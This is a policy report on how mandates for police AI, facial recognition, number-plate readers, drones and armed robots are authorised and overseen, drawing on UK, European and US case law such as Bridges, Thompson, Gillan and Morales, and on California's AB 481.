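# Oversight of police AI and robotic force before deployment, and the risks of vague authorisation

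## Police AI, robotic force and the mandates that allow them

Police forces in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise faces, track vehicles, fly drones and draft reports. Some also own remotely operated robots that could injure or kill people if armed. Each use is based on a mandate, which is the statute, ordinance, code or police policy that permits the tool and sets the terms for using it. Overseeing the police largely means comparing what officers did with what the mandate allowed.

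That comparison fails when the mandate is so loose that no use could break it. *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026) describes two uses of the same American network of number-plate cameras. A Florida officer is accused of looking up his estranged wife's car more than 700 times, and a Texas sheriff's deputy searched nationwide for a woman suspected of having had an abortion. No plausible policy permits the first use, but whether the second broke a rule depends on the policy's wording. If the policy allows searches for "any law enforcement purpose", a violation would be very hard to show.

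### The tools

Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a numerical template and scores its similarity to stored templates. The police set a threshold, and the software discards possible matches that score below it. POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology, says some police systems use a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Live facial recognition (LFR) checks video of people in the street against a watchlist of people the police want to find. It sends alerts to nearby officers, who decide whether to stop the person. It scanned 4.6 million faces in England and Wales in 2024, and 13 of the 43 forces there used it in March 2026. *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (Jacques, 2025) gives a consultancy's count of 613 deployments between 2015 and September 2025, 76% of them in the last two years of that period.

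A false alert is a match the system reports for someone who is not the person sought. According to POST, the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, had 10 false alerts among 2,077 alerts in 2024–25. That is about 0.5% of alerts, or 0.0003% of all faces scanned, and both figures are quoted as "the" error rate.

Arrests per face scanned vary widely. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports 173 arrests during a six-month pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, which more than 470,000 people passed. That is roughly one arrest for every 2,700 people. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, cites 117 arrests from 2.2 million scans in Essex over two years, and 44 from 1.7 million in London in the first four months of 2026. The London figure is hard to reconcile with Croydon's because the two periods overlap by three months, so the counts presumably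 cover different deployments.

Retrospective facial recognition starts from a stored image, such as a still from a shop camera, and returns a list of the most similar faces in a database. An operator checks the list before anything goes to investigators. UK forces search the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records, and POST counts 252,798 such searches in 2024. A third form runs on an officer's phone and checks one person on the spot. Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* mentions its use on unconscious people.

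Number-plate readers photograph every passing vehicle and log its plate, make, colour and distinguishing marks with the time and place. Officers can search these records by plate or description, often across thousands of jurisdictions. After the shooting at Brown University in December 2025, Providence police knew only that they were looking for a grey Nissan with Florida plates. Gioino recounts that they searched the network, found 14 earlier passes by the car and got its plate number. Flock Safety, the largest supplier, has said it runs more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities and records about 20 billion scans a month. Young Americans for Liberty, which campaigns against the cameras, takes these figures from the Washington Post. SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* reports that volunteers had mapped about 133,000 readers of all makes by August 2026.

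A "drone as first responder" takes off from a fixed base, often a rooftop, when an emergency call comes in, and streams video to officers before they arrive. Software increasingly flies the drones, so one operator can run several at once. These flights go beyond the pilot's line of sight and need a waiver from the US Federal Aviation Administration. Techdirt's *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (2026) reports that over 1,000 agencies obtained one between April 2025 and February 2026, compared with 976 waivers in the seven years before. The total includes fire services, and an agency with a waiver may not yet have a programme.

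AI report writers turn the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft narrative for the officer to correct and sign. The best known is Axon's Draft One, which the US Justice Department's COPS Office describes as based on ChatGPT. San Francisco police have piloted it for citations and lower-level cases, according to Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026). In *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*, Jones (2026) found a small but growing number of departments using such tools in that state. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) examined public records on Draft One and found that readers of a finished report often cannot tell which parts the software wrote.

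Officers tend to start using general-purpose AI assistants, the chatbots that anyone can open on a phone, without any decision by their agency. "They may not be using it with anybody's approval," one police leader said of officers at a meeting summarised in the National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026). The institute reports that 83% of the agencies there had formally deployed some AI tool and 44% had trained nobody. These figures are best read as a rough indication, because only 13 agencies attended, Microsoft provided the funding, and neither percentage is possible if each agency is counted once. PowerDMS, a vendor with an interest in the results, found a similar pattern in a larger survey of 1,975 public safety staff. Its *AI in Public Safety* (2026) reports that 22.8% use AI to support operations and that half the agencies using AI have no formal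 policy.

Remotely operated robots are the least automated of these tools. An officer drives a wheeled or tracked machine from a distance. It sends back video and sound, and it can open a door, carry a phone to a barricaded suspect or move a suspected bomb. An armed robot or drone carries something able to injure or kill, including less-lethal equipment, such as pepper spray or electric shock devices, that is not intended to kill. Public data on police robots is incomplete, but the wording of their mandates is clearly contentious. In 2022, San Francisco's supervisors approved a policy that allowed police to kill with robots, then reversed the decision within days.

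### Who grants permission, and who can change it

Permission to use a tool usually comes in layers, and a different body controls each.

| Layer | Who can change it | United States | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | California's SB 34, on sharing number-plate data | None specific to facial recognition; the government plans one |
| Local ordinance | The city council or county board | Berkeley's Surveillance Technology Ordinance | No direct equivalent |
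| Code of practice or professional guidance | Ministers, a regulator or a professional body | No binding national code for police AI | The College of Policing's Authorised Professional Practice |
| Police policy | The chief, in some cities with the council's consent | Berkeley's Policy 351, on fixed cameras | Each force's own policy on facial recognition |
| Purchase contract | Buyer and vendor together, sometimes the vendor alone | Flock's Master Services Agreement | Agreements with suppliers such as NEC and Idemia |

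In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 also binds member states directly. Drone waivers are a different kind of permission, which the aviation regulator grants based on collision risk and which does not determine whom the police may film.

The upper layers are public and slow to change, but a few people can quickly rewrite the lower ones, which hold most of the detail. Police policy normally includes the use policy, which sets out what a tool is for, who may use it and how. Contracts get less attention and can undo everything above them. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026) shows how. The city's police wanted to add fixed cameras, private video feeds and drones to an existing Flock contract. State law forbids sharing plate data with agencies outside California, and the city's ordinance requires legally enforceable sanctions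 for intentional violations. But the proposed contract let Flock upgrade its platform without the city's consent and capped the company's liability at about a year's fees.

The board reports a nearby example from Mountain View, where Flock had silently enabled one setting that opened local data to federal agencies and another that opened it to police across the state. More than 250 California agencies ran about 600,000 unauthorised searches over more than a year, although nobody in Mountain View had changed the policy. The police chief switched off all 30 cameras and the council ended the contract.

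A vendor can also tighten the rules. In August 2026 Flock announced that every police customer would have to enter a case code before each search and run a tool that flags abnormal behaviour (Rankin and Lauer, 2026, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*). People interviewed for the article disagree about who should set the limits. Robert Frommer, of the Institute for Justice, a law firm that litigates against the cameras, called the changes "window dressing" and wants judges to decide on searches, with warrants. Chuck Wexler, who heads a think tank of police executives, expects the right balance to come from department policy. That would keep the rules close to people who know the work, but it would also let the police loosen them. Neither wants the vendor in charge, which is reasonable because a company that can impose a safeguard on its customers can generally withdraw it.

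In England and Wales, police permission to use facial recognition comes from common law, general legislation, codes and force policies. Campaigners have taken the Metropolitan Police to court over how much discretion its policy leaves to officers. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office concedes that the present rules form a "patchwork" and promises a specific statute, a legal code of practice and a watchdog that could seek an injunction against a force. These changes would come through the Police Reform Bill, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

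### Why the period before deployment matters

Before a police force deploys a tool, the money is unspent and no one relies on it, so a council can easily refuse it or attach conditions. After deployment, refusing means retraining staff, replacing hardware, moving data and explaining to detectives why a lead they used last month is no longer available. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board said the city's leverage was "highest before signing". Under the contract the board was reviewing, the city could leave only by proving a material breach, which the contract did not define, and then giving Flock 30 days to fix it. The board had received the contract less than 27 hours before its meeting.

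Reliance on a system can discourage a city from dropping it as much as contract terms can. West Hollywood renewed its Flock contract unamended despite loud opposition at council meetings, and a lawyer Gioino interviewed suggested that council members hesitated to remove something the county sheriff had come to rely on. Cities ended 82 Flock contracts between August 2021 and May 2026, 39 of them in the last five months of that period, but only after the cameras had already collected the data.

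Early scrutiny can also fail because the buyer may not know what to ask. Vendors of report-writing software claim to cut writing time by 80% to 90%, but the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* points out that most departments have nobody on staff who can judge whether that is true. The National Policing Institute would train procurement staff first, because the contract sets data rights and performance standards.

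Britain, by contrast, has deployed live facial recognition ahead of a statute that is still to come. Police forces have used it since 2015, the government is tripling the number of camera vans, and the Metropolitan Police plans fixed cameras in the West End by the end of 2026. Deploying first has some merit, because the Croydon pilot produced arrest figures that no forecast could have supplied, and Parliament can use them when it legislates. But Parliament will also be deciding whether to take away equipment that forces already own and use, which is harder than declining to buy it.

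### The seven parts of a mandate

An enforceable mandate has seven parts. The example here is a search of number-plate records, but a mandate for a face search or an armed robot has the same parts.

1. The permitted purpose states what the tool is for. "Public safety" excludes almost nothing, whereas a list of offences excludes everything that is not on it.
2. A trigger is a condition that must hold before anyone uses the tool, for instance an open investigation and a stated reason to connect the vehicle with it.
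3. The approver is the person who says yes. Prior authorisation means approval of a particular use, before it starts, by someone other than the officer who wants it. An urgent exception lets the officer act first in an emergency and seek approval afterwards.
4. Evidence required beforehand covers the facts that the officer must put to the approver. For the tool as a whole it covers test results and an impact assessment, a written study of likely effects on rights, equality and accuracy that the force completes before deployment.
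5. The record, or log, shows who used the tool, when and why.
6. An outside check, or audit, compares actual uses with the mandate. The person doing it must stand outside the chain of command that made those uses.
7. The consequence of breach may fall on the officer as discipline, on the force as loss of the tool, or on the vendor as a financial penalty. A sunset clause, which ends a permission on a set date unless someone renews it, adds pressure of a milder sort.

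The parts depend on one another. Without a trigger, an auditor with a perfect log can see every search but has no basis for calling any of them wrong. If there is no log, the auditor has only the officer's word that the trigger was met, however strict it is. If the last part is missing, the others risk becoming what *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) calls symbolic safeguards, which are accountability processes that lack meaningful enforcement. The paper compares six surveillance and security systems, and treats Flock's cameras and Britain's facial recognition vans, alongside Chinese and Russian systems, as possible instruments of authoritarian practice. The term can be useful even to readers who doubt that framing.

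### A working test of enforceability

The wording of a rule is strong if an outsider, such as an auditor, a judge or a defence lawyer, could show from the log and case files that a given use broke the rule. The outsider should not have to rely on the officer's account of what he or she was thinking.

If a rule permits plate searches "for legitimate law enforcement purposes" and the log holds only a name and a time, an outsider can prove a breach only in flagrant cases, such as when the plate belongs to the officer's wife. The Institute for Justice has documented more than 150 cases of misuse and error with plate readers. It thinks the true number is higher because, as Gioino reports, officers rarely have to give a specific reason for a search. A stricter rule could require the number of an open case about a listed offence, and require the vehicle to appear in that case file. An officer could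 still enter the number of an unrelated case, but an outsider could prove the breach by opening the file and showing that the vehicle isn't in it.

The test measures whether anyone can enforce a rule, so a rule can pass it and still permit far too much. The test also allows words that call for judgement, such as "necessary" or "proportionate". Police leaders are right that no list can cover every emergency. Courts apply such words daily, but they need recorded facts to do so.

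The Home Office says the proposed British law will confine live facial recognition to occasions "when officers believe wanted people could be present in an area". Wanted people could be present in central London on any afternoon, so if the bill says no more than that, an outsider would struggle to identify any deployment that broke it. Requiring officers to write down beforehand whom they expect to find, and on what information, would make it possible to catch a force breaking the rule.

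## How courts decide that a mandate is too vague

In Europe, judges can rule a police power unlawful because its wording is too vague, even if nobody has shown that officers abused it. Their authority comes from the European Convention on Human Rights, which British courts apply through the Human Rights Act 1998. Article 8 protects private life and allows a public authority to interfere with it only "in accordance with the law" and only where the interference is necessary in a democratic society. Articles 10 and 11, on free expression and assembly, carry an equivalent condition.

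Meeting that condition requires obeying domestic law, and the domestic rule itself must be clear and binding enough to count as law. Lawyers call the second part the quality-of-law requirement.

### The four parts of the test

A power needs some basis in domestic law. British police meet this requirement easily, because the common law gives them a duty to prevent and detect crime and lets them gather and keep information for that purpose. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the High Court's latest ruling on LFR, Holgate and Farbey (2026) trace the use of the cameras to these general powers. The powers don't cover physically intrusive methods, such as entering a home or taking a DNA swab, which require a statute. LFR involves no entry, contact or force, so on this view the police can use it without a statute.

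The rules must also be accessible, meaning that the police have published them and people can understand them. An internal order that outsiders cannot read does not meet this requirement.

The law must also be foreseeable, meaning that people can tell in what circumstances, and on what conditions, the police may use the power. The public must be able to know what sort of person the police may target and in what sort of case. But a suspect isn't entitled to know when the police will tap his phone, as the European Court of Human Rights accepted in *Malone v United Kingdom* (1984). In *Rotaru v Romania* (2000), the same court faulted a law on secret intelligence files that set no limits on the kind of information kept, the people covered, the circumstances, the procedure or the length of storage.

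Finally, the law must protect people against arbitrary use. British judges now rely on Lord Sumption's formulation in *Gallagher*, a 2019 Supreme Court case. A measure fails if a discretion's reach is "in practice dependent on the will of those who apply it" and no legal rule controls it. Lord Sumption added that very vague or general wording can have the same effect as an openly unlimited power. Lord Bingham had earlier said that the law must exclude "whim, caprice, malice, predilection", or any purpose other than the one for which the power exists.

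Under this approach, a very wide power can be lawful as long as rules govern the choices made under it. The rules need not cover every eventuality. Judges worry about rules that are too rigid as well as too loose, because a rule that leaves no room for judgement can force an officer to interfere with someone's rights for no good reason.

The more intrusive a power is, the more precise the rules governing it must be. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal placed live facial recognition (LFR) between two older cases. In one, the police had kept notes on a peace campaigner's attendance at protests. In the other, they had kept fingerprints and DNA from people who had not been convicted. The court put LFR in the middle because the technology was new, it processed the faces of crowds of people who were of no interest to the police, the law treated the data as sensitive, and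 the processing was automatic. The judges rejected the force's argument that using LFR was just like taking photographs.

### Why this question comes before proportionality

Proportionality is a separate test, which courts apply only if they have already found that the measure qualifies as law. They consider whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure serves it, whether something less intrusive would work, and whether the benefit justifies the harm to the people affected.

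Courts take the questions in this order partly because they can't judge whether a use was proportionate unless some rule or record sets out what the police were supposed to be doing. Proportionality is also a matter of degree, whereas a measure either has the quality of law or does not. For that reason, the Court of Appeal in *Bridges* found it "a little curious" that the trial judges had upheld the South Wales rules while suggesting periodic review.

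So a force can lose a case without having treated anyone badly. That happened in *Bridges*, where the judges thought the effect on the claimant was negligible and would have rejected the complaint about proportionality. A force can also write a clear policy, follow it exactly and still interfere with people's rights more than its aims justify.

### South Wales: who and where

Ed Bridges complained that South Wales Police had scanned his face twice in Cardiff, on a shopping street in December 2017 and at an arena in March 2018. The force had advertised both deployments. The first led to two arrests, and at the second the system picked out a person who had made a bomb threat at the same event a year earlier.

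The force relied on three layers of rules. The Data Protection Act 2018 required a law enforcement purpose and strict necessity. A national code on surveillance cameras contained twelve principles to which police chiefs had to "have regard", but breaking the code did not in itself make anyone liable. The third layer was the force's own documents. The Court of Appeal found that none of the three specified who could go on a watchlist or where the cameras could go.

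On the "who" question, one document listed people wanted on suspicion of an offence, people wanted on a warrant, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges accepted the first three categories as objective, but the last could cover anyone of interest to the police. A later document from the same force left that category out, so a reader could not tell whether it still applied.

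The force's operating procedure was detailed, but it did not govern who was eligible for the watchlist, which was the point in dispute. It capped the list at 2,000 images because of a limit in the supplier's contract, set a maximum rate of false alerts and advised against including children.

On where the system could be used, the force could point only to a statement that it had used it at "all event types", from concerts and sport to indoor arenas. The Court of Appeal objected that this described past practice and set no rule. Nothing in the documents required, for example, reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist would be there. A commander of a certain rank usually made the decision, but the judges did not accept seniority as a substitute for criteria. Bridges won on this ground and on his challenges to the force's data protection and equality assessments.

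The judges declined to draft a better policy, but they suggested what one might contain. Clear limits on who could be put on a watchlist might also settle where the cameras could be used, because police would normally use them where they had reason to expect the people on the list. The judges also wanted the rules to require instant deletion of unmatched faces, which the South Wales documents described but did not make mandatory.

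### Mr Thompson's stop

The London case began on 23 February 2024, when Metropolitan Police cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson to a man on the watchlist. Mr Thompson, a 39-year-old Black man, volunteers with a group that tries to keep young people out of violence. The man on the watchlist was his brother, who was on bail over an allegation that he had seriously injured Mr Thompson. A court had issued a warrant for the brother after he allegedly broke that bail.

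The officers doubted that they had the right man, but they still questioned him, asked him to prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. A passport photograph on his phone helped to establish who he was. Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that supported his claim, says that the stop lasted over 20 minutes and that officers checked him for scars and tattoos.

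Mr Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the group's director, sued in May 2024. Within weeks the force asked for a pause while it reviewed its policy, and accepted that parts of the old text were unclear and could look more permissive than intended. It published a replacement on 11 September 2024. The claimants dropped their original grounds and challenged the new policy instead, and the force paid Mr Thompson a settlement. As a result, no court decided whether the rules in force when officers stopped him had the quality of law.

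### The September 2024 policy

The new policy confines LFR to three situations, which it calls use cases, and attaches its own watchlist and location rules to each.

| Use case | What justifies a deployment | Who may be on the watchlist | Where the cameras may go |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Hotspots | A small area with a high or fast-rising crime rate, or one where missing people are likely to be | For crime: suspects for offence types typical of that hotspot, serious-crime suspects, people the courts want, and people under certain court orders or public protection arrangements. For missing people: all those the force is looking for | The hotspot, or access routes within about 300 metres |
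| B. Protective security | Critical national infrastructure, or a public event where intelligence points to a likely threat | People with terrorism or national security convictions, suspects for serious crimes or offences that threaten the public, people the courts want, and people under certain bans or orders | Within about 300 metres of the site, or at nearby transport access points |
| C. Specific intelligence | Intelligence that an eligible person is likely to be at a location | Serious-crime suspects, people the courts want, offenders under public protection arrangements, missing or vulnerable people, and some victims of serious crime | That location |

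Big Brother Watch credits the lawsuit with removing broad categories such as people at "risk of harm", "victims" and "associates" of others on the list. That is largely right, although victims of serious crime and vulnerable people can still be listed under the third use case.

An officer who wants to deploy the cameras applies in writing and attaches assessments of the effects on the community, equality and data protection. An authorising officer must refuse if the deployment would be disproportionate or if a less intrusive method would achieve the aim. During the operation, one commander is in charge of strategy and another can suspend or stop the deployment at any time. Officers must keep logs. Holgate and Farbey thought this chain of command was very far from individual whim. However, the force doesn't need approval from anyone outside it to deploy the cameras.

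The claimants focused on crime hotspots, which the policy defines as areas 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the rise in crime, is in the top quarter for the local police command. Officers may identify a hotspot from crime data, intelligence "and/or operational experience as to future criminality". The claimants argued that "operational experience" was subjective and so let officers choose the place.

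The judges disagreed. They read the phrase as meaning the force's collective knowledge of policing London, and that knowledge still had to point to an area in the top quarter. They considered this quite different from the "professional intuition" of a single constable, which the Strasbourg court had objected to in an earlier case. They added that the public would expect the police to use what they know, and that no policy could set out every way experience might matter.

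This is persuasive about hunches, but the words "and/or" still let officers rely on experience alone, even to predict future crime. Someone checking a deployment afterwards could test a ranking from crime data for accuracy, but could challenge a choice based on experience only if the officers had recorded what that experience was.

The parties also disputed the link between the people on the list and the place. Counsel for the claimants pointed out that a man who lived and offended in south-west London could be on the list for a deployment in the north-east. The force replied that the list had to reflect the types of offence common in the hotspot. There are eleven such types, including theft, drugs and immigration offences, so the link is fairly loose. The force also conceded that three groups need no connection with the location: suspects for serious crimes, people wanted by the courts,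 and offenders under public protection arrangements.

Holgate and Farbey accepted this because, if police are properly using the cameras to look for some people, adding more names does not make the scan more intrusive for passers-by. That holds for someone who walks past without triggering an alert, but less obviously for someone like Mr Thompson, since each added face is another chance of a false alert. In tests that the judges cited, a watchlist of 10,000 produced false alerts about ten times as often as one of 1,000.

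The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public body that intervened in the case, gave evidence on 130 deployments in London between September 2024 and May 2025. The watchlists averaged 15,537 people, and the cameras scanned about 1.7 million faces. On average, the system positively identified 0.06% of the people on a list, or roughly nine per deployment. The claimants noticed that some lists had the same number of names, which suggested that officers had reused them in different places. The judges agreed that this might have happened, but said it concerned how officers applied the policy, not whether the policy was law.

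Finally, the judges relied on the policy's section on proportionality. It identifies clinics, schools and places of worship as sensitive, warns about deterring protesters, and tells officers that a deployment becomes harder to justify as it affects more people. This gives the section some content, although the claimants dismissed it as an instruction to obey the law. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) describes the constraints as "clear, interlocking and cumulative", and on that basis the court upheld the policy and dismissed the claim.

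### How much of London, and why it did not matter

The claimants wanted to show that the police could in practice go almost anywhere. Martin Utley, a professor at University College London who normally models health services, estimated that hotspots covered 47% of the Metropolitan Police area and access routes covered another 38%, for a total of 85%.

The force answered that Professor Utley had counted back gardens, private buildings and the Thames. It calculated that hotspots covered 25% of London, and that the parts of them where officers could place cameras covered 7.6%. Utley then restricted his analysis to roads and paths and arrived at 62%. The definition of a hotspot may explain some of the remaining gap. An area qualifies if its crime rate is either high or rising fast, so up to half of a police command could be a hotspot if different areas lead on each measure. The force reached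 its figure with a grid of hexagons and a scoring formula, which a senior police witness explained to the court, but neither appears in the definition that the judges quoted.

The judges refused to admit Professor Utley's reports. The share of London covered, they wrote, had no inherent link with lawfulness, and the claimants had not challenged the decision to use the top quarter instead of, say, the top tenth. His figures also left out the rules on watchlists and proportionality. No one had asked him to study how busy the areas were, although the claimants argued that police could pick any crowded spot. The police witness showed that some hotspots are quiet and that busy places such as Tate Modern and Tower Bridge do not qualify.

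The judges were right that a broad rule need not be arbitrary. A law requiring cameras on every street would cover all of London and leave officers no choice about location. But Lord Sumption's test concerns discretion "in terms or in practice", and if a rule excludes few of the places where police would want to go, officers keep most of the real choice. Coverage figures therefore seem relevant to the test, though they cannot settle it.

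### What the claimants left out

The claimants accepted that the police have the power to use LFR and did not argue that the London policy was disproportionate. They brought no challenge under the public sector equality duty, and the judges described their point about race as "no more than faintly asserted". They also did not identify a specific safeguard that the policy lacked. Writing for Inforrm, William Page of Birmingham Law School called the handling of discrimination a missed opportunity and noted that the court never considered whether the force's use of LFR was necessary.

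*Bridges* may partly explain the narrow approach. The Court of Appeal had held there that a negligible effect on one person does not become weighty because thousands of others experience it too. But that claim concerned two specific deployments, and the judges left open whether a court should count everyone affected when someone challenges a general policy. The London claimants could have argued that it should.

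The ruling also did not cover permanent cameras, such as the system already installed in Croydon. The judges declined to consider where such systems might lead because they thought the question was speculative. SC Media reported the West End plan two months later.

Big Brother Watch announced in April 2026 that Mr Thompson was seeking to appeal, and began raising money for the appeal.

### Gillan: a power that passed at home and failed in Strasbourg

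The London ruling may not be final, as the history of section 44 of the Terrorism Act 2000 suggests. Section 44 let a senior officer authorise constables to stop and search anyone in a chosen area, without suspicion, if the senior officer considered this "expedient" for preventing terrorism. In 2003 police used the power on Kevin Gillan and Pennie Quinton near a demonstration at a London arms fair.

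On paper, the power had many controls. Authorisations covered a defined area for up to 28 days, the Home Secretary had to confirm them, officers had to record their searches, and an independent reviewer reported to Parliament every year. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, upheld the power in 2006, and Lord Bingham counted eleven constraints on its abuse. According to the later judgment, as published on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, the government also argued that intelligence about attacks is rarely complete, and that a constable who had to prove reasonable grounds might hesitate to search a real terrorist.

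In January 2010, the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously against the United Kingdom over police stop and search powers (MacDonald, 2010, *European Court of Human Rights finds against the Government in Gillan case*). An officer could authorise the powers if he considered it "expedient", which the judges noted means no more than "advantageous" or "helpful" (European Court of Human Rights, *Gillan and Quinton v. the United Kingdom*). He therefore never had to decide that the powers were necessary, and a constable could use them on a hunch. The court concluded that the powers were "neither sufficiently circumscribed nor subject to adequate legal safeguards against abuse" (European Sources Online, *Case of Gillan and Quinton v. the United Kingdom*). It later refused the government's request to take the case to its Grand Chamber (UK Human Rights Blog, 2010, *Stop and search powers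 under review as European Court reject UK appeal*).

The record set out in the judgment on lagen.nu shows how little the controls achieved in practice. The Metropolitan Police renewed its authorisation for the whole of London month after month. Searches in England and Wales under section 44 rose from 37,197 in 2006/07 to 117,278 the following year. Lord Carlile, the independent reviewer, reported in 2009 that none of the thousands of searches had ever led to a conviction for a terrorism offence. He still wanted to keep the power, but saw no justification for covering all of London permanently. In 2012 Parliament replaced section 44 with a power that a senior officer can authorise only if they reasonably suspect that an act of terrorism will take place and consider the authorisation necessary.

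Holgate and Farbey distinguished *Gillan* because the constables in that case had no criteria for choosing whom to stop. They contrasted it with *Roberts* (2015), in which the Supreme Court upheld a power to search for weapons without suspicion. That power requires a reasonable belief supported by evidence, a defined area, a short period and a written record. The distinction is fair, and a camera scan is also less intrusive than a physical search. But *Gillan* shows that a national court can check each safeguard and still miss the weakness of the condition that triggers the power.

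### Data analysis in Germany and a protester in Moscow

The German Federal Constitutional Court was more demanding in its judgment of 16 February 2023 on police data analysis. Laws in Hesse and Hamburg allowed police to use software to connect their databases and find links between people, in individual cases where this was needed to prevent certain serious crimes. Police in Hesse were using software from the American company Palantir. The laws set hardly any limits on the data or the methods, so the analysis could include victims, witnesses and others who had given the police no reason to investigate them.

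The court made the threshold for using a tool depend on what the tool can do. If a law leaves the data and methods unrestricted, police may run an analysis only when there is a specific danger to something as important as life or liberty. If the legislature narrows the data and methods, it may set a lower threshold. The judges struck down Hamburg's clause and let Hesse keep a restricted version of its own until the end of September 2023 at the latest. They decided the case largely on proportionality, so it isn't an exact parallel to *Bridges*, but the ruling gives legislators much more concrete instructions.

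In July 2023 the Strasbourg court gave its first judgment on police facial recognition, *Glukhin v Russia*. Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of the journey online. He argued that they used facial recognition to identify him and, a week later, to catch him in the metro. A Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of a demonstration. Russian law permitted the use of biometric data in connection with the administration of justice, which could cover court proceedings of any kind. The law set no limits on who the police could target or for what purpose.

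The Strasbourg judges strongly doubted that such a law had the required quality, but they did not decide that point. They ruled against Russia because using facial recognition on a peaceful protester was not necessary in a democratic society. They also said that live use requires detailed rules and the highest level of justification. Holgate and Farbey do not discuss *Glukhin*. An appeal court could easily distinguish a prosecution for peaceful protest from a search for wanted suspects, but it would find the general remarks about detailed rules harder to distinguish.

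### Why American courts ask a different question

The United States has a well-developed law of vagueness, but it applies mainly to criminal prohibitions. A criminal statute must be clear enough for people to know what to avoid, and it must set at least minimal guidelines for police enforcement. In *Chicago v Morales* (1999) the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that let officers order a group to disperse if they reasonably believed that the group was loitering and that one person in it belonged to a gang. The ordinance defined loitering as remaining in one place "with no apparent purpose". In three years the police had issued more than 89,000 dispersal orders and arrested over 42,000 people for disobeying them.

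A policy on cameras or plate readers doesn't prohibit the public from doing anything, so a person whom the police have scanned normally can't challenge it as void for vagueness. The usual challenge is under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. Courts then decide whether a particular use was a search and whether it was reasonable, and the clarity of the department's rules matters little. In *Whren v United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused to make reasonableness depend on local police regulations, even though plainclothes officers had apparently broken their department's rules by making a traffic stop. An American city that wants an enforceable mandate generally has to write the conditions and the remedy into its own law.

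### Can a policy that police rewrite themselves count as law?

In Britain, a public body's own policy can make a mandate precise enough, provided that the policy is public and operates within a wider legal framework that courts can enforce. The Court of Appeal relied on a Strasbourg case in which a secure hospital's policy on isolating patients had passed this test. English judges also generally hold a public body to its published policy unless it has a good reason to depart from it. A London deployment outside the three use cases would therefore be open to challenge.

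There is a decent practical case for this arrangement. The Metropolitan Police replaced its policy less than seven months after officers stopped Mr Thompson, while Parliament has not yet passed a statute on the subject. Police also know which details cause problems on the street. A statute would not guarantee clarity, since the power in *Gillan* came from one.

The objection is that the Commissioner both writes the policy and must follow it. Without anyone else's agreement, the force could replace "upper quartile" with "upper half", publish the change and double the area in which it may look for crime hotspots. Lord Sumption's test excludes powers whose scope depends on the will of those who apply them. The London policy satisfies that test for the officer who fills in the form, but much less clearly for the force as a whole.

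Lord Kerr, dissenting in a 2015 Supreme Court case about searches at ports, thought that judges should assess a power by its potential reach, even if those who hold it use it with restraint. Counsel for Bridges urged the same approach. The Court of Appeal instead ruled only on the deployments before it and left future uses to later cases. Courts ordinarily work this way, but it benefits a party that can change the rules between cases. Mr Thompson's original complaint, for example, ended in a settlement over a policy that no longer existed.

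American and German judges have been less willing to rely on police self-regulation. In *Morales*, the Chicago police had an internal order restricting enforcement to certain officers and areas. The Supreme Court gave the order little weight because it would not provide a defence to someone arrested outside those areas. The German court allows the police to write technical details, but the legislature must set the main limits itself and ensure that the police record and publish the details they write.

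The German division seems better. A published policy can bind a constable, and it is suitable for setting out camera positions, forms and training. The categories of people on a watchlist and the conditions for choosing a location are better set in statute, because they decide how far the power reaches. If the planned British statute fixed both, the force could still revise its hexagons, but it would need Parliament's approval to widen the search.

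## Approval by elected bodies before a tool is bought or used

Parliament has not yet voted on police facial recognition, but some American councils and county boards have voted on police technology for about ten years. They have this power because a state statute or local ordinance bars police from buying or using certain equipment until elected members approve a policy for it.

Friedman and Ponomarenko argue for such laws in *Democratic Policing* (2015), an American law review article. An environmental agency that wants to limit a pollutant normally needs a statute authorising it to do so, and it must publish a draft rule and consider public comments. But a police department usually works from a general instruction to enforce the criminal law and writes its own rules, often in private. Judges review police conduct only afterwards, and they don't decide whether a city needs drones or on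 what terms police should use them. Friedman and Ponomarenko want legislation or public rule-making to settle such questions in advance for surveillance, searches and force.

### What California's AB 481 requires

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 481* (2021), the state's main law of this kind, covers fifteen categories of "military equipment", though much of this equipment never belonged to an army. The first category is "unmanned, remotely piloted, powered aerial or ground vehicles", so small camera drones and bomb-disposal robots need approval whether or not they are armed. The list also includes weaponised vehicles of any kind, armoured carriers, tear gas, projectile launchers and assault rifles.

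The original list named particular products, such as the Taser Shockwave. The California Legislature later replaced these names with general descriptions, so that other makers' versions need approval too. Another bill, in the 2023–24 session, would have limited the first category to weaponised machines. The version of the section on FindLaw, a legal reference site, was current in January 2026 and has no such limit.

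Facial recognition, number-plate readers and report-writing software are not on the list. A council can add "any other equipment" that it thinks needs more oversight. But a final clause excludes "general equipment" that the federal Defense Logistics Agency has not designated as prohibited or controlled, and the statute does not define that term.

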